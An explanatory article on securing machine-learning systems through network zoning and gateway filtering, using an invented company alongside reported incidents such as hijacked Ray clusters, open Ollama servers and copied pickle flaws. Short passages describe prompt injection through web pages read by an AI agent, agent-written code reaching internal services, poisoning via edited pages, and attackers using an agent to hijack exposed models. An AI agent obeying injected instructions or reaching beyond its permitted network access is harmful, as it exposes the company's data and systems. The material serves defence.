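# Network segmentation and gateway filtering for machine-learning systems

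## What does a machine-learning system expose to a network?

Network segmentation divides a computer network into zones, which are groups of machines under one access policy, and allows only chosen traffic between them. Traffic between zones passes through a gateway, a device or program at the boundary that can inspect it and then allow or block it. Machine-learning systems, which learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, need segmentation because they usually consist of several machines that constantly exchange data. An attacker who gets into one machine may be able to move on to the rest, which security engineers call lateral movement.

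This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company trains a language model partly on its customers' records and sells access to the model over the internet. The model consists of 70 billion learned numbers, called model weights, stored at two bytes each, so the whole model is a 140-gigabyte file. Anyone who copies that file has the model. The company's system has seven parts.

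| Part | What it does | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Copies customer records and public web pages into a data store | 10.1.0.0/24 |
| Training cluster | 128 machines with eight processors each, which compute the weights | 10.2.0.0/16 |
| Weight store | Keeps finished and half-finished weights | 10.3.0.0/24 |
| Inference servers | Run the finished model to answer requests | 10.4.0.0/24 |
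| Public interface | Receives customers' requests | 10.5.0.0/24 inside, 203.0.113.10 outside |
| Researchers' laptops | Start and watch training jobs | 10.6.0.0/24 |
| AI agent | Lets the model browse the web and use tools over many steps | 10.7.0.0/24 |

An address is a 32-bit number that identifies a machine on a network, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. A subnet is a block of addresses that begin with the same bits, and its size is written as a slash followed by the number of shared bits. A /24 subnet leaves 8 bits free, which gives 256 addresses, and the cluster's /16 leaves 16 bits free, which gives 65,536.

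The inside addresses all begin with 10, which makes them private. Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Address Allocation for Private Internets*, described three blocks of addresses that any organisation may use internally without asking anyone. Because thousands of organisations use the same blocks, internet providers are supposed to reject routes to them, so an outsider cannot count on traffic sent to 10.3.0.5 reaching this company's weight store. The same document sorts machines by how much outside access they need: none, a few services through a gateway, or full access. Here the weight store belongs in the first group, the training cluster in the second and the public interface in the third. But private addresses were meant to conserve address space, and Rekhter and colleagues wrote that their memo did not deal with security. Any other machine in the organisation, including a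 researcher's laptop, can still reach the weight store unless something blocks it.

### One user request

A customer in a café types a question into the company's app. The app opens a connection to 203.0.113.10 on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine the traffic is for. IANA, which keeps the port registry, sets aside ports 0 to 1023 for system services, 1024 to 49151 for other registered services, and 49152 to 65535 for temporary or private use. The café's router has a table of routes, each of which pairs a block of addresses with the neighbour that should get traffic for it. The router sends traffic for any other address to the café's internet provider, whose routers forward the data in much the same way until it arrives.

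The data reaches a firewall at the company's edge. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with different security postures. It is the most familiar kind of gateway. The simplest firewalls compare each connection's source, destination and port with a list of rules. This company's list is an allowlist, which lets anyone reach 203.0.113.10 on port 443 and blocks everything else. Traffic that enters a zone is called ingress, and traffic that leaves it is called egress. The terms are relative to the zone, so when the public interface passes the question inward, the same data is egress for the interface and ingress for the inference servers.

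Next the app and the interface set up TLS, the standard method of encryption in transit. They agree on a version and a set of algorithms, the interface presents a certificate that proves whose machine it is, and they work out a shared secret key, which they use to encrypt everything from then on. The current text of the standard dates from July 2026. Its announcement, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), says the purpose is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery.

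The interface checks the customer's account and forwards the question to an inference server, say 10.4.0.11 on port 8000, over what can be called the serving connection. The company's model is spread over several machines, so the servers must also exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they produce. They loaded the weights earlier, over a connection to the weight store. If the question contains a link to a picture, the server may fetch the picture itself, which is an egress connection to a destination that the customer chose. If the question needs research, the agent opens web pages. The answer travels back to the café a few words at a time, as the model generates it, and the interface saves a copy of the conversation in the data store. One question can therefore involve at least seven connections, only one of which the customer knows about.

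### One training job

Weeks earlier, the collection program read customer records from the company's sales database, downloaded many web pages and wrote both to the data store. A researcher then submitted a training job from a laptop. Many clusters accept jobs through a program such as Ray, an open-source framework that spreads code across machines.

The cluster's machines download some software packages from the internet, read the training data from the data store and begin computing. The 1,024 processors each work on a share of the problem and combine their corrections to the weights after every step, so most of the cluster's traffic stays inside it. Every so often, the machines write a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, to the weight store. When the job ends, the inference servers load the last checkpoint.

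### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to copy the weights or the data, alter them, use the computing power, or stop the service.

To copy a model's weights, a thief needs access to the connections that carry checkpoints into the weight store or finished weights out to the inference servers. The thief also needs an egress path that can carry 140 gigabytes. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, singles out weights as a particularly critical component because they condense the results of expensive computing, data collection and algorithmic improvements. Customer records are exposed along the collection connection and wherever the company saves conversations. Theft of the weights may also expose these records. The *Security Policy* for PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, warns that someone could potentially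 recover training data from a trained model.

Someone with access to the data store can change what the model learns, and someone who can write to the weight store can replace the trained model. The server that runs the model can also expose it to changes. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lets operators require a secret key, but according to its *Security* guide, the key covers only some of the functions the server offers over the network. The functions left open include ones that run the model, pause it and update its weights. An attacker who can reach the server directly, without going through the public interface, may therefore be able to steal computing time, stop the service or change the model, all on the same port. The vLLM developers recommend a reverse proxy, a gateway that stands in front of the server and passes on only the functions on its allowlist. OpenVINO's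 *Security Considerations* gives the same advice for another model server, which has no access restrictions or encryption of its own on these interfaces.

Job submission is worse because an attacker can use it to pursue every aim. According to Ray's *Security* guide, anybody who can reach the ports for its dashboard and job service can run any code on the cluster, and Ray does not distinguish legitimate experiments from malicious software. In this company, that gives the attacker 1,024 processors, and attackers have obtained processors from real clusters in this way. The attacker can also read and write whatever those machines can, which here means the training data and the checkpoints.

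Because the customer connection is open to the public, an attacker can stop the service without breaking in, by sending requests that take far more computation than others. By default, a user can request up to 16,384 separate answers in a single call to vLLM. Its developers suggest that public services consider a cap such as 64 or 128. A cap of 64 would cut the maximum by a factor of 256.

### Two meanings of "unsecured network"

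People use the phrase for two rather different situations, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched.

In the first, strangers can read or change the traffic. The café's Wi-Fi is the usual example, though an internet provider is in the same position. TLS deals with most of this, but it does not hide everything. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that the encrypted form of a message is as long as the original plus a constant:

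size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Encryption hides the words of a model's answer, but an onlooker can still see the length and timing of each piece sent. If encryption adds 22 bytes to each piece, pieces of 4, 9 and 2 bytes travel as 26, 31 and 24. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to identify the topic from sizes and timing alone. They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 of the models, the classifier found 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The projection deserves some caution, because a sample of 11,716 cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000, which would flag two or three unrelated conversations per 10,000.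 Some providers have since added countermeasures. The researchers tested three, which were padding messages with random lengths, sending words in batches and adding dummy packets. Each weakened the attack but did not stop it.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and found a similar leak. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy and which of six kinds of request the user had made 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The conditions favoured the observer, because the classifier chose from a known list and the recordings came from right beside the user. The leak still looks real, but it exposes the subject of a conversation and doesn't give anyone access to the company's systems.

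The second kind of unsecured network is an internal one where every user is trusted, and training clusters are the clearest example. The PyTorch developers state that, for speed, the library's distributed features send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without any checks. Anyone on the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the person doing the training. The developers do not count this as a vulnerability, because they built these features for internal networks only. vLLM relies on the same features, and according to its guide, one of them may listen on all of a machine's network interfaces even when the model runs on a single machine. If the example company allows unrestricted traffic among its seven subnets, an attacker who compromises one researcher's computer through a malicious attachment can in effect take over the cluster.

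Encrypting connections does not protect a service that accepts commands from anyone, because an attacker can use an encrypted connection too. Ray's operators can turn on TLS and, since version 2.52.0, require a login token, but its developers say neither replaces an isolated network. The developers of these tools have left much of the work of keeping strangers out to the people who run the network, whose first step is to decide which machines belong together in a zone.

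### What arrives by permitted routes

Some attacks, including some forms of data poisoning, don't break any network rules. For example, an attacker can edit a web page that a company's collection program is about to download, so that the model learns something false or picks up a hidden trigger. The company opens the connection itself, to a site it meant to visit. A firewall can keep an intruder from altering the data store directly, but it can't check whether a page is true.

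A firewall that reads only addresses and ports also cannot distinguish a customer's question about making a weapon from one about making soup. Customers can send thousands of carefully chosen questions and study the answers to learn about the model or its training data. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls this an oracle attack. It concludes that conventional controls must be supplemented with ones specific to machine learning, but cautions that nobody was testing those newer controls in a standard way and that some fail against attackers who adapt. Gateways that read the text of requests can catch some of these requests.

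A firewall can only partly protect the agent. A web page can contain instructions aimed at the model (prompt injection), and a firewall won't stop the agent from reading a page it is allowed to visit, but it does determine what the agent can reach afterwards. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, a partly isolated environment on the machine. By default that container has no network isolation, so code written under the influence of a hostile page might reach the company's internal services. The trade publication TechInformed reports that government guidance on AI agents lists network egress, along with deleting critical records, as an example of an action that should need a person's approval. For an agent that opens hundreds of pages a day, approving a list of destinations in advance seems more realistic than approving each page.

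## What have attackers gained by reaching machine-learning systems over a network?

In the cases investigators have documented, attackers mostly gained computing power and passwords. Some of the machines they took over also held models and training data, but no report discussed here confirms that anyone stole a model's weights. Other findings come from researchers who scanned the internet for open machines or discovered a flaw, and it is often unclear whether an attacker ever got in.

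### Hijacked Ray clusters

The best-documented attacks are on Ray, the framework through which many clusters accept training jobs. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters that were open to the internet, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo's later report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), reported that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole data and secrets such as passwords.

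The attackers did not have to defeat any protection, because Ray's job service required no login. Ray's developers disputed that this was a flaw and never patched it. Instead, they published configuration advice, writing that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster".

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found that a different group had been using the same opening, possibly since September 2024. One of the hijacked clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The group typically used only about 60% of a cluster's capacity so that the owners would not notice. For the example company, that would be 614 of its 1,024 processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz give a rental price of $3 to $4 an hour for an A100, an Nvidia processor common in training clusters. At that price, the company would lose $44,000 to $59,000 worth of computing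 a day.

The intruders also took credentials that gave full control of a company's production database, and they used hijacked clusters to attack websites and to find more open clusters. On one server they could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, but the report does not show that they copied it.

Closing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. They distributed their software from GitLab, a code-hosting site, until it removed their account on November 5. By November 10 they had moved to its competitor GitHub. GitHub blocked them a week later, and they opened a new account within two hours.

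A firewall that refused outside connections to the job service would have kept both groups out. Lumelsky and Elbaz also recommend that the service listen only on an internal address, and that outside users reach the dashboard through a proxy that checks authorisation. Only strict egress rules could have limited the damage, because the mining traffic was encrypted and used port 443, so a firewall that allowed web traffic to any destination would have let it pass. An allowlist of destinations would have stopped the mining traffic, but perhaps not the downloads, since many clusters legitimately fetch software from GitHub.

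Oligo's most quoted figure is its November 2025 count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Oligo says this number had grown tenfold since early 2024, but also that it started at a few thousand, and these can hardly both be right. It confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo also sells software that detects such attacks.

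Attackers can reach Ray even when outside connections are blocked. On August 17, 2026 the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, confirmed that attackers were using another flaw in Ray and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix or stop running the software, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, had published an entry on the flaw almost nine months earlier. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes an attack that works through a developer's web browser and affects versions before 2.52.0. Giving Ray a private address does little to stop this attack, because the browser is already inside the network and the traffic crossing the edge firewall looks like an employee visiting a website. Besides updating Ray, a company can keep it off machines used for web browsing and block those machines from its ports.

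### Open model servers

Ollama is an open-source program that lets people run language models on their own hardware. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and it does not require a login. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, notes that anyone can then list, use and copy the models on the server, load new ones or create their own.

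The largest count is in *Silent Brothers*, which found 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The study was a joint project of SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, and was reported in January 2026 by The Hacker News (2026). More than half of the servers were on the kind of network that serves homes. About 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model have other programs carry out actions. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, open access and missing logins the most severe risk it found. The 48% figure probably overstates the danger, because a model can carry the tool-calling label without being connected to any tools.

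In a later scan, on November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). Cornelißen explains that a stranger who loads or creates a model leaves an entry in the list. On 3,091 servers Rapid7 found entries whose names suggested outside access, some of which included the server's own address, and on 1,817 it found models that had come from a bare numerical address. This is closer to evidence of intrusion than a count of open servers, but Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also points out that it is still an inference from names. An owner could have created some of the entries, but a stranger who only sends questions adds nothing to the list, so the true share could also be higher.

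*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who use an AI agent to automate the takeover of exposed models. The agent then uses the models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, while the server's owner pays for the computing.

Two broader scans covered other AI software. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports on one by Censys, and *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports on one by Mysterium VPN. The four counts differ greatly.

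| Scan | What it counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama servers seen at least once in 293 days | Published January 2026 | 175,108 |
| Censys, reported by Hinton | Servers exposing AI-related software of any kind | July 2026 | 267,915 |
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints | Published September 2026 | 36,769 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers in one scan | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 |

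The first row counts every Ollama server that appeared over almost ten months, so its difference from the last row doesn't show that most owners have since closed their servers. About 63,000 of the servers in the first row (36%) appeared only once. Home connections often change address, so the scan may have counted some machines several times. A core of about 23,000 servers accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings, and an attacker could count on finding those again.

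The Censys total rose by 63% in nine months, from 164,088 in October 2025. Exposure of industrial control systems rose by only 4%, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). More than two fifths of the Censys total, 113,926 servers, run one product, n8n. It automates office tasks, increasingly with AI models, and stores the credentials for every system it connects, so an attacker who breaks into an n8n server may also get into those systems. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these servers, and 76% of those, about 77,000, ran a version with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure does not prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

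Mysterium found that only 2% of the endpoints it counted, around 735, had a standard web login in front of them. Worried readers are potential customers for both companies. Censys sells tools for finding exposed machines, and Mysterium sells a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into a private network.

A login would stop casual visitors, but attackers can exploit some flaws without logging in. In August 2026 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), the flaw could let attackers run code without authenticating. A firewall that admits only known machines protects against both casual visitors and attacks that need no login. The owner of an Ollama server can get the same protection by keeping the default setting.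 People who need to reach the server from elsewhere can connect through a VPN, although attackers break into VPN devices as well.

### Flaws copied between inference engines

An inference engine is a program, such as vLLM, that runs a trained model. Its parts often run as separate processes, sometimes on separate machines, and pass messages to one another. Several engines sent these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library, and packed them with pickle, a format built into Python. A pickled message can contain instructions that run when the receiver unpacks it. If the receiver accepts messages from anyone, anyone who can reach it can run code on its machine.

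Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, reports that Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other engines, because developers had copied the code from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular reused code from both in its Max Server. Meta replaced the format in October 2024, Nvidia added a check on incoming messages in May 2025, and Modular changed its format in June. When the report appeared in November 2025, Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang had only a partial fix.

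Lumelsky lists vLLM as fixed because a new version of its core replaced the old one. But in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the vLLM developers say they decided not to repair the old core, which was already off by default, because the repair would have been invasive. They told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. They also say the flaw affects only models split across several machines in a particular way, which they do not expect to be common. However, the example company's 70-billion-parameter model is the sort that people do split across machines.

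Another flaw in vLLM could expose an internal connection even when the operator had given it a private address. The operator would reasonably assume that the service listened only at that address, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the underlying PyTorch component listened on every network interface. A firewall rule against outside connections would still have blocked them.

A researcher discovered ShadowMQ, and Lumelsky does not report that attackers used it. Oligo demonstrated the attack on Nvidia's and Modular's engines. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, and some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. It is hard to say how many did, because a lot of non-AI software also uses ZeroMQ.

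On July 16, 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the same weakness in another part of SGLang in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). Two weeks later it published six more flaws in the program. One of them lets a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights from a server whose operator has not set any access keys. No patch existed when either notice appeared. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the service away from untrusted networks, segment their own network, turn off the pickle format in one setting and disable functions they did not use. Neither notice reports an actual attack. The flaw that lets attackers copy weights is the most direct threat to weights in these cases, and an operator could block it by controlling who can reach the server.

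### DeepSeek's open database

On January 29, 2025 (the date given by The Stack), the cloud-security company Wiz announced that a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek was open to the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations and secret keys. Visitors had full control of the database without a password, so they could have read, changed or deleted records. According to InfoQ (2025), Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said an attacker could also have gained further access inside DeepSeek's systems.

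DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Nobody outside the company can say whether someone else had found it first. But Nagli found it simply by checking which of DeepSeek's services were open to the internet, and other people routinely run such checks.

The exposed service was an ordinary database, so securing the model server would not have protected those conversations. The example company keeps saved conversations in its data store at 10.1.0.0/24, which does not need to accept connections from the internet. A firewall rule that blocks all outside traffic to that subnet would have prevented this exposure even if the database had no password. A password would also have helped against an intruder already inside the network.

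### Why the software trusts its network

Most of these programs came from settings where the network was trusted, such as a research group's own cluster, where every user was a colleague. PyTorch's developers say its distributed features, which lack authorisation "for performance reasons", are "not built for use in untrusted environments or networks". The vLLM guide describes all communication between the machines that share a model as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network.

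Ray's purpose is to run code that users send it, so its developers cannot remove that ability. Lumelsky also blames the pace of open-source AI development, in which teams copy whole components from one another to save time and seldom check whether they are secure.

The developers' position is defensible, since a program for private clusters need not withstand the open internet. But many people install the program without reading the warning, or later connect the cluster to something its designers didn't anticipate. Security lists then differ on what counts as a flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database includes the original Ray problem, although Ray's developers dispute it. In *CVE-2024-48063*, the Linux distribution Debian calls a similar report about PyTorch a "non issue" because the documentation reserves the feature for internal communication.

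The practical result for operators is the same under either label. No update removes the behaviour, and a scanner that looks for programming errors will not find one, as Lumelsky and Elbaz warn about Ray. A company that installs every update immediately can still leave its cluster open to anyone who can reach the right port.

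## How is a machine-learning network divided into zones?

Engineers divide a network by grouping the machines that need the same protection, listing the connections that must pass between the groups, and blocking all the others. Putting the groups on separate subnets is not enough, because routers normally forward traffic between subnets unless someone configures them to refuse it. The example company has seven subnets, but without such rules an attacker can treat them as a single zone.

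### What the standards ask for

Under control 8.22 of ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security practices, an organisation divides its network into zones (also called domains) according to how much it trusts the machines, how critical they are and how sensitive their information is. Zones can also match departments, such as finance or marketing. Where traffic may cross between zones, a gateway at the boundary controls it according to the organisation's access policy.

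In ISO/IEC 27001, the companion standard that auditors use to certify companies, the control is a single sentence. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.22* explains that it requires organisations to separate groups of services, users and systems. The control leaves the details open, so two companies could satisfy it with very different networks. ISMS.online's *Enhancing Security with ISO 27002 Control 8.22* advises organisations to balance security against operational needs.

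Control SC-7 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at its outer boundary and at key points inside, put publicly accessible machines on separate subnetworks, and connect to outside networks only through gateways. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gives the control's current text in *System and Communications Protection* and adds that traffic may not flow unrestricted from public machines to internal ones.

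Control SC-32 covers separation within a system. The organisation decides which components belong in separate domains and whether to separate them physically or logically, with software on shared equipment. Physically separated components can be in different racks in one room, in different rooms or at different sites, according to Open Security Architecture's *SC-32 System Partitioning*.

SP 800-53 has three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. SC-7 is in all three (STIGViewer, *Boundary Protection*), but SC-32 is in none (CSF Tools, *SC-32*). A company using the high baseline would have to add SC-32 to get a rule about partitioning off its weight store.

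### From the internet to the weight store

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Baseline security requirements for network security zones* (2021) describes a much more detailed model, with a series of zone types, each harder to reach from the internet than the last. An organisation can have several zones of the same type. All traffic between two zones passes through an interface point that connects only those two.

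To fit this model, the example company has to change its network. Its data collection subnet contains both the customer records and the programs that download arbitrary web pages, so the company splits the subnet's 256 addresses into two blocks of 128. The data store keeps 10.1.0.0/25, and the collectors get 10.1.0.128/25. A new subnet, 10.8.0.0/24, holds a model gateway, which checks who is querying the model and how much they may use it, and a package mirror, which keeps copies of approved software. Another new subnet, 10.9.0.0/24, is for administrators. The company also adds a web proxy next to the public interface to fetch web pages for internal machines.

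| Zone type | The company's machines | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Public interface, web proxy | A controlled entrance that stores no sensitive data |
| Operations | Model gateway, package mirror, AI agent, collectors, laptops | No direct incoming traffic from the internet |
| Restricted | Data store, training cluster, inference servers | No direct route to or from the internet, and authentication of every machine |
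| Highly restricted | Weight store | Access only from the company's own zones, with stricter rules for machines and staff |
| Management | Administrators' machines | A separate network for configuring all the others |

The machines in the operations and restricted rows do not all share a zone. The laptops, for example, are in a different operations zone from the agent. The company has ten zones in total.

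The interface in the public access zone ends the customer's connection and opens a new one to the model gateway, which then opens another to an inference server. No single connection runs from the customer to the internal network. The inference servers hold a copy of the weights, so they belong in a restricted zone. In the Canadian model, traffic from the public access zone reaches a restricted zone only through an operations zone, so the public interface no longer connects to the inference servers directly.

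In the Canadian model, each zone has a named authority who approves network changes before anyone makes them, and the zone's equipment records traffic for later audit. *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's cyber-security centre (NCSC-NZ), recommends that access to sensitive networks also depend on who the user is and require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a separate device.

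The weight store has the strictest controls. The NSA and its partner agencies, including the Canadian Centre, suggest a highly restricted zone as one way to isolate weights. They also recommend two-person control, so that no employee can access the weights alone. *Security Controls Related to Model Weights*, a list from the US research organisation RAND, includes keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. Under that control, researchers at the example company can't keep a checkpoint on a laptop.

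The Canadian Centre rates attackers on a numbered scale and designs its public access and restricted zones to resist those up to level Td4. It assumes that attackers at the next level, Td5, could defeat the network controls in both zones, and suggests a highly restricted zone where such attackers are a concern. These levels are design targets rather than test results. The Centre also warns that network measures do little to protect a machine from attacks that arrive through an application's legitimate interface, such as a query that exploits a flaw in the inference server.

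### The table of permitted flows

In the Canadian Centre's shorter guide for all organisations, *Top 10 IT security actions*, an organisation first lists its information, then classifies it by how much protection it needs and groups the systems with the same needs. The company has now done this and can write down which connections its work requires. Databases often use port 5432, web proxies often use port 3128, and administrators usually log in on port 22.

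| Source | Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Public interface, 203.0.113.10 | 443 | Customers' requests |
| Public interface | Model gateway, 10.8.0.10 | 443 | Pass on questions |
| Model gateway | Inference servers | 8000 | Get answers |
| Model gateway | AI agent | 443 | Hand over research tasks |
| AI agent | Model gateway | 443 | Call the model |
| Model gateway | Data store, 10.1.0.10 | 5432 | Save conversations |
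| Collectors | Sales database | 5432 | Read customer records |
| Collectors | Data store | 5432 | Store records and web pages |
| Laptops | Job server, 10.2.0.10 | 443 | Submit and watch training jobs |
| Training cluster | Data store | 5432 | Read training data |
| Training cluster | Package mirror, 10.8.0.20 | 443 | Install approved software |
| Training cluster | Weight store, 10.3.0.5 | 443 | Write checkpoints |
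| Inference servers | Weight store | 443 | Read finished weights |
| Collectors, agent, laptops, package mirror | Web proxy, 10.5.0.20 | 3128 | Reach the web |
| Web proxy | Internet | 443 | Fetch pages and software |
| Administrators' machines | All zones | 22 | Maintenance |
| Anything else | Anything else | Any | Refused |

The direction of each connection in this table matters because most modern firewalls are stateful, which means they track each connection they allow and let the replies through. The inference servers can request and receive files from the weight store, but the weight store can't open a connection to them.

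Writing the table forces the company to decide about connections that nobody planned. Previously, an inference server could fetch a picture from any address that a customer put in a question. The table doesn't allow this, so the public interface has to fetch the picture through the web proxy and pass it on. The training cluster can now download packages only from the mirror, not from the internet. Researchers can still submit jobs, but only through one server, which can require a login. They can't reach the cluster's other ports, including the ones that attackers used to hijack Ray clusters.

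The first version of such a table is probably incomplete. This one has no row for DNS, the service that looks up the address for a name, and many programs would stop working without it. Engineers usually discover such gaps when something breaks, when they are under pressure to add a broad rule quickly. For example, a rule that lets the whole training cluster connect to any address on any port would fix a failed download but undo most of the segmentation.

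### Counting connections

A count shows how much zoning can remove. Suppose a smaller company has 60 machines on a flat network, which is one without internal boundaries. Each machine can open a connection to 59 others:

60 × 59 = 3,540

These are ordered pairs, so a connection from A to B counts separately from one from B to A. If the company divides the machines into five zones of twelve, each machine can connect only to the eleven others in its own zone:

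5 × 12 × 11 = 660

The division removes 2,880 pairs, or 81%, but the permitted flows restore some of them. A rule that lets one machine connect to one other restores a single pair, while a rule that lets one whole zone connect to another restores 12 × 12 = 144. Five zones allow 5 × 4 = 20 zone-to-zone rules, which together would restore all 2,880 pairs.

The total can mislead, however. Suppose the five zones contain public servers, inference servers, weight storage, laptops and office equipment, and compare two designs:

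- **Design A:** One public server may connect to one inference server, which may connect to one machine in weight storage. The total is 660 + 2 = 662 pairs.
- **Design B:** The public server may connect to the inference server, but the storage machine opens the connection that delivers the weights. All twelve laptops may also connect to all twelve pieces of office equipment. The total is 660 + 2 + 144 = 806 pairs.

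Design B has 144 more pairs than design A, but it protects the stored weights better. In design A, an attacker who takes over the public server can try to break into the inference server and continue from there to weight storage. This attack needs only the two permitted connections, so removing 2,878 pairs doesn't prevent it. In design B, no series of permitted connections leads from the public server to weight storage. The inference server still has a copy of the model it runs, so design B mainly protects the originals and any unreleased models.

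The company with the 70-billion-parameter model has a similar chain in its table, from the public interface to the model gateway, the inference servers and the weight store. It can break the last link in the same way, by having a machine in the weight store's zone send out finished weights after two people approve the release. It can then remove the row that lets inference servers connect to the weight store.

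But a shorter chain runs from a researcher's laptop to the training cluster and on to the weight store. An attacker who controls the laptop may not need a software flaw, because the job server is meant to run the code that researchers submit. The company can't so easily reverse the flow from the cluster to the weight store, since the cluster has to save checkpoints throughout the job. It could let each job write its own checkpoints without being able to read or overwrite those of other jobs, and require a second person to approve any job that uses the full cluster.

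Zoning also does little inside the cluster. Its 128 machines form 128 × 127 = 16,256 ordered pairs, and most of these pairs must be able to communicate during training because the machines constantly combine their results.

### How engineers enforce the zones

A flow table has no effect until equipment or software applies it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2012), a cyber-intelligence agency, wrote that segmentation must be impossible to bypass. The agency's *Implementing network segmentation and segregation* (2025) lists ways to build it, from routers to cloud settings.

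**Separate hardware** is the most straightforward method. Each zone has its own switches and cables, and the gateway is the only link between two zones, so an attacker can't get around it by changing a setting on a shared switch. The Canadian Centre recommends physical separation for the boundaries around public-facing machines and around the management zone. The management zone is an obvious candidate because it is the only one in the company's table that can connect to every other zone. Separate hardware costs more because the company has to buy and maintain equipment for each zone.

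**Virtual local area networks (VLANs)** divide one physical switch into several logical networks. The switch assigns each port or piece of traffic to a numbered network and delivers traffic only to machines in the same network. Traffic between networks has to go through a router or firewall, which applies the flow table. The Canadian Centre cautions that logical separation may give less assurance than physical separation. A flaw in the shared device, or a mistake in its settings, can affect every zone on it.

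**Cloud private networks** do the same on a provider's equipment. In AWS, Amazon's cloud, customers put machines into security groups, which are sets of rules about what traffic the members may receive and send. A rule can name another group as the source instead of an address. For example, the inference servers' group could accept traffic on port 8000 only from the model gateway's group, and the rule would still work if the gateway's address changed.

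Google Cloud enforces its firewall rules at every virtual machine, so the rules can also block traffic between two machines in the same network. This allows microsegmentation, which is segmentation down to single machines or programs. Each rule has a priority, and lower numbers take precedence. If a company denies all incoming traffic at priority 1000 and allows port 8000 from the model gateway at priority 900, the firewall allows the gateway's traffic on that port and blocks all other incoming traffic. If someone mistakenly gives the second rule priority 1100, the firewall blocks the gateway too.

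**Kubernetes network policies** apply inside a cluster. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs in containers across many machines, and a pod is a group of containers that share an address. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a policy selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may accept (ingress) or open (egress). If policies restrict both ends of a connection, both must allow it. To let the model gateway reach the inference servers, the company would then need an egress rule for the gateway's pods and an ingress rule for the inference pods.

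Unlike Google's rules, Kubernetes network policies have no order and cannot deny a specific connection. Once a policy restricts a pod in one direction, Kubernetes blocks all traffic in that direction except what some policy allows. The permissions add up, so one forgotten policy that allows all traffic overrides every stricter policy on the same pod.

The policies have other gaps, at least as of version 1.36:

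- They can't force traffic through a common gateway or record which connections they blocked. The company would need other software for both.
- They can't stop a pod from receiving traffic from the machine it runs on, so an attacker who controls that machine can still reach the pod.
- Most implementations ignore them for pods that use the machine's own network address. Some training jobs run this way for speed.

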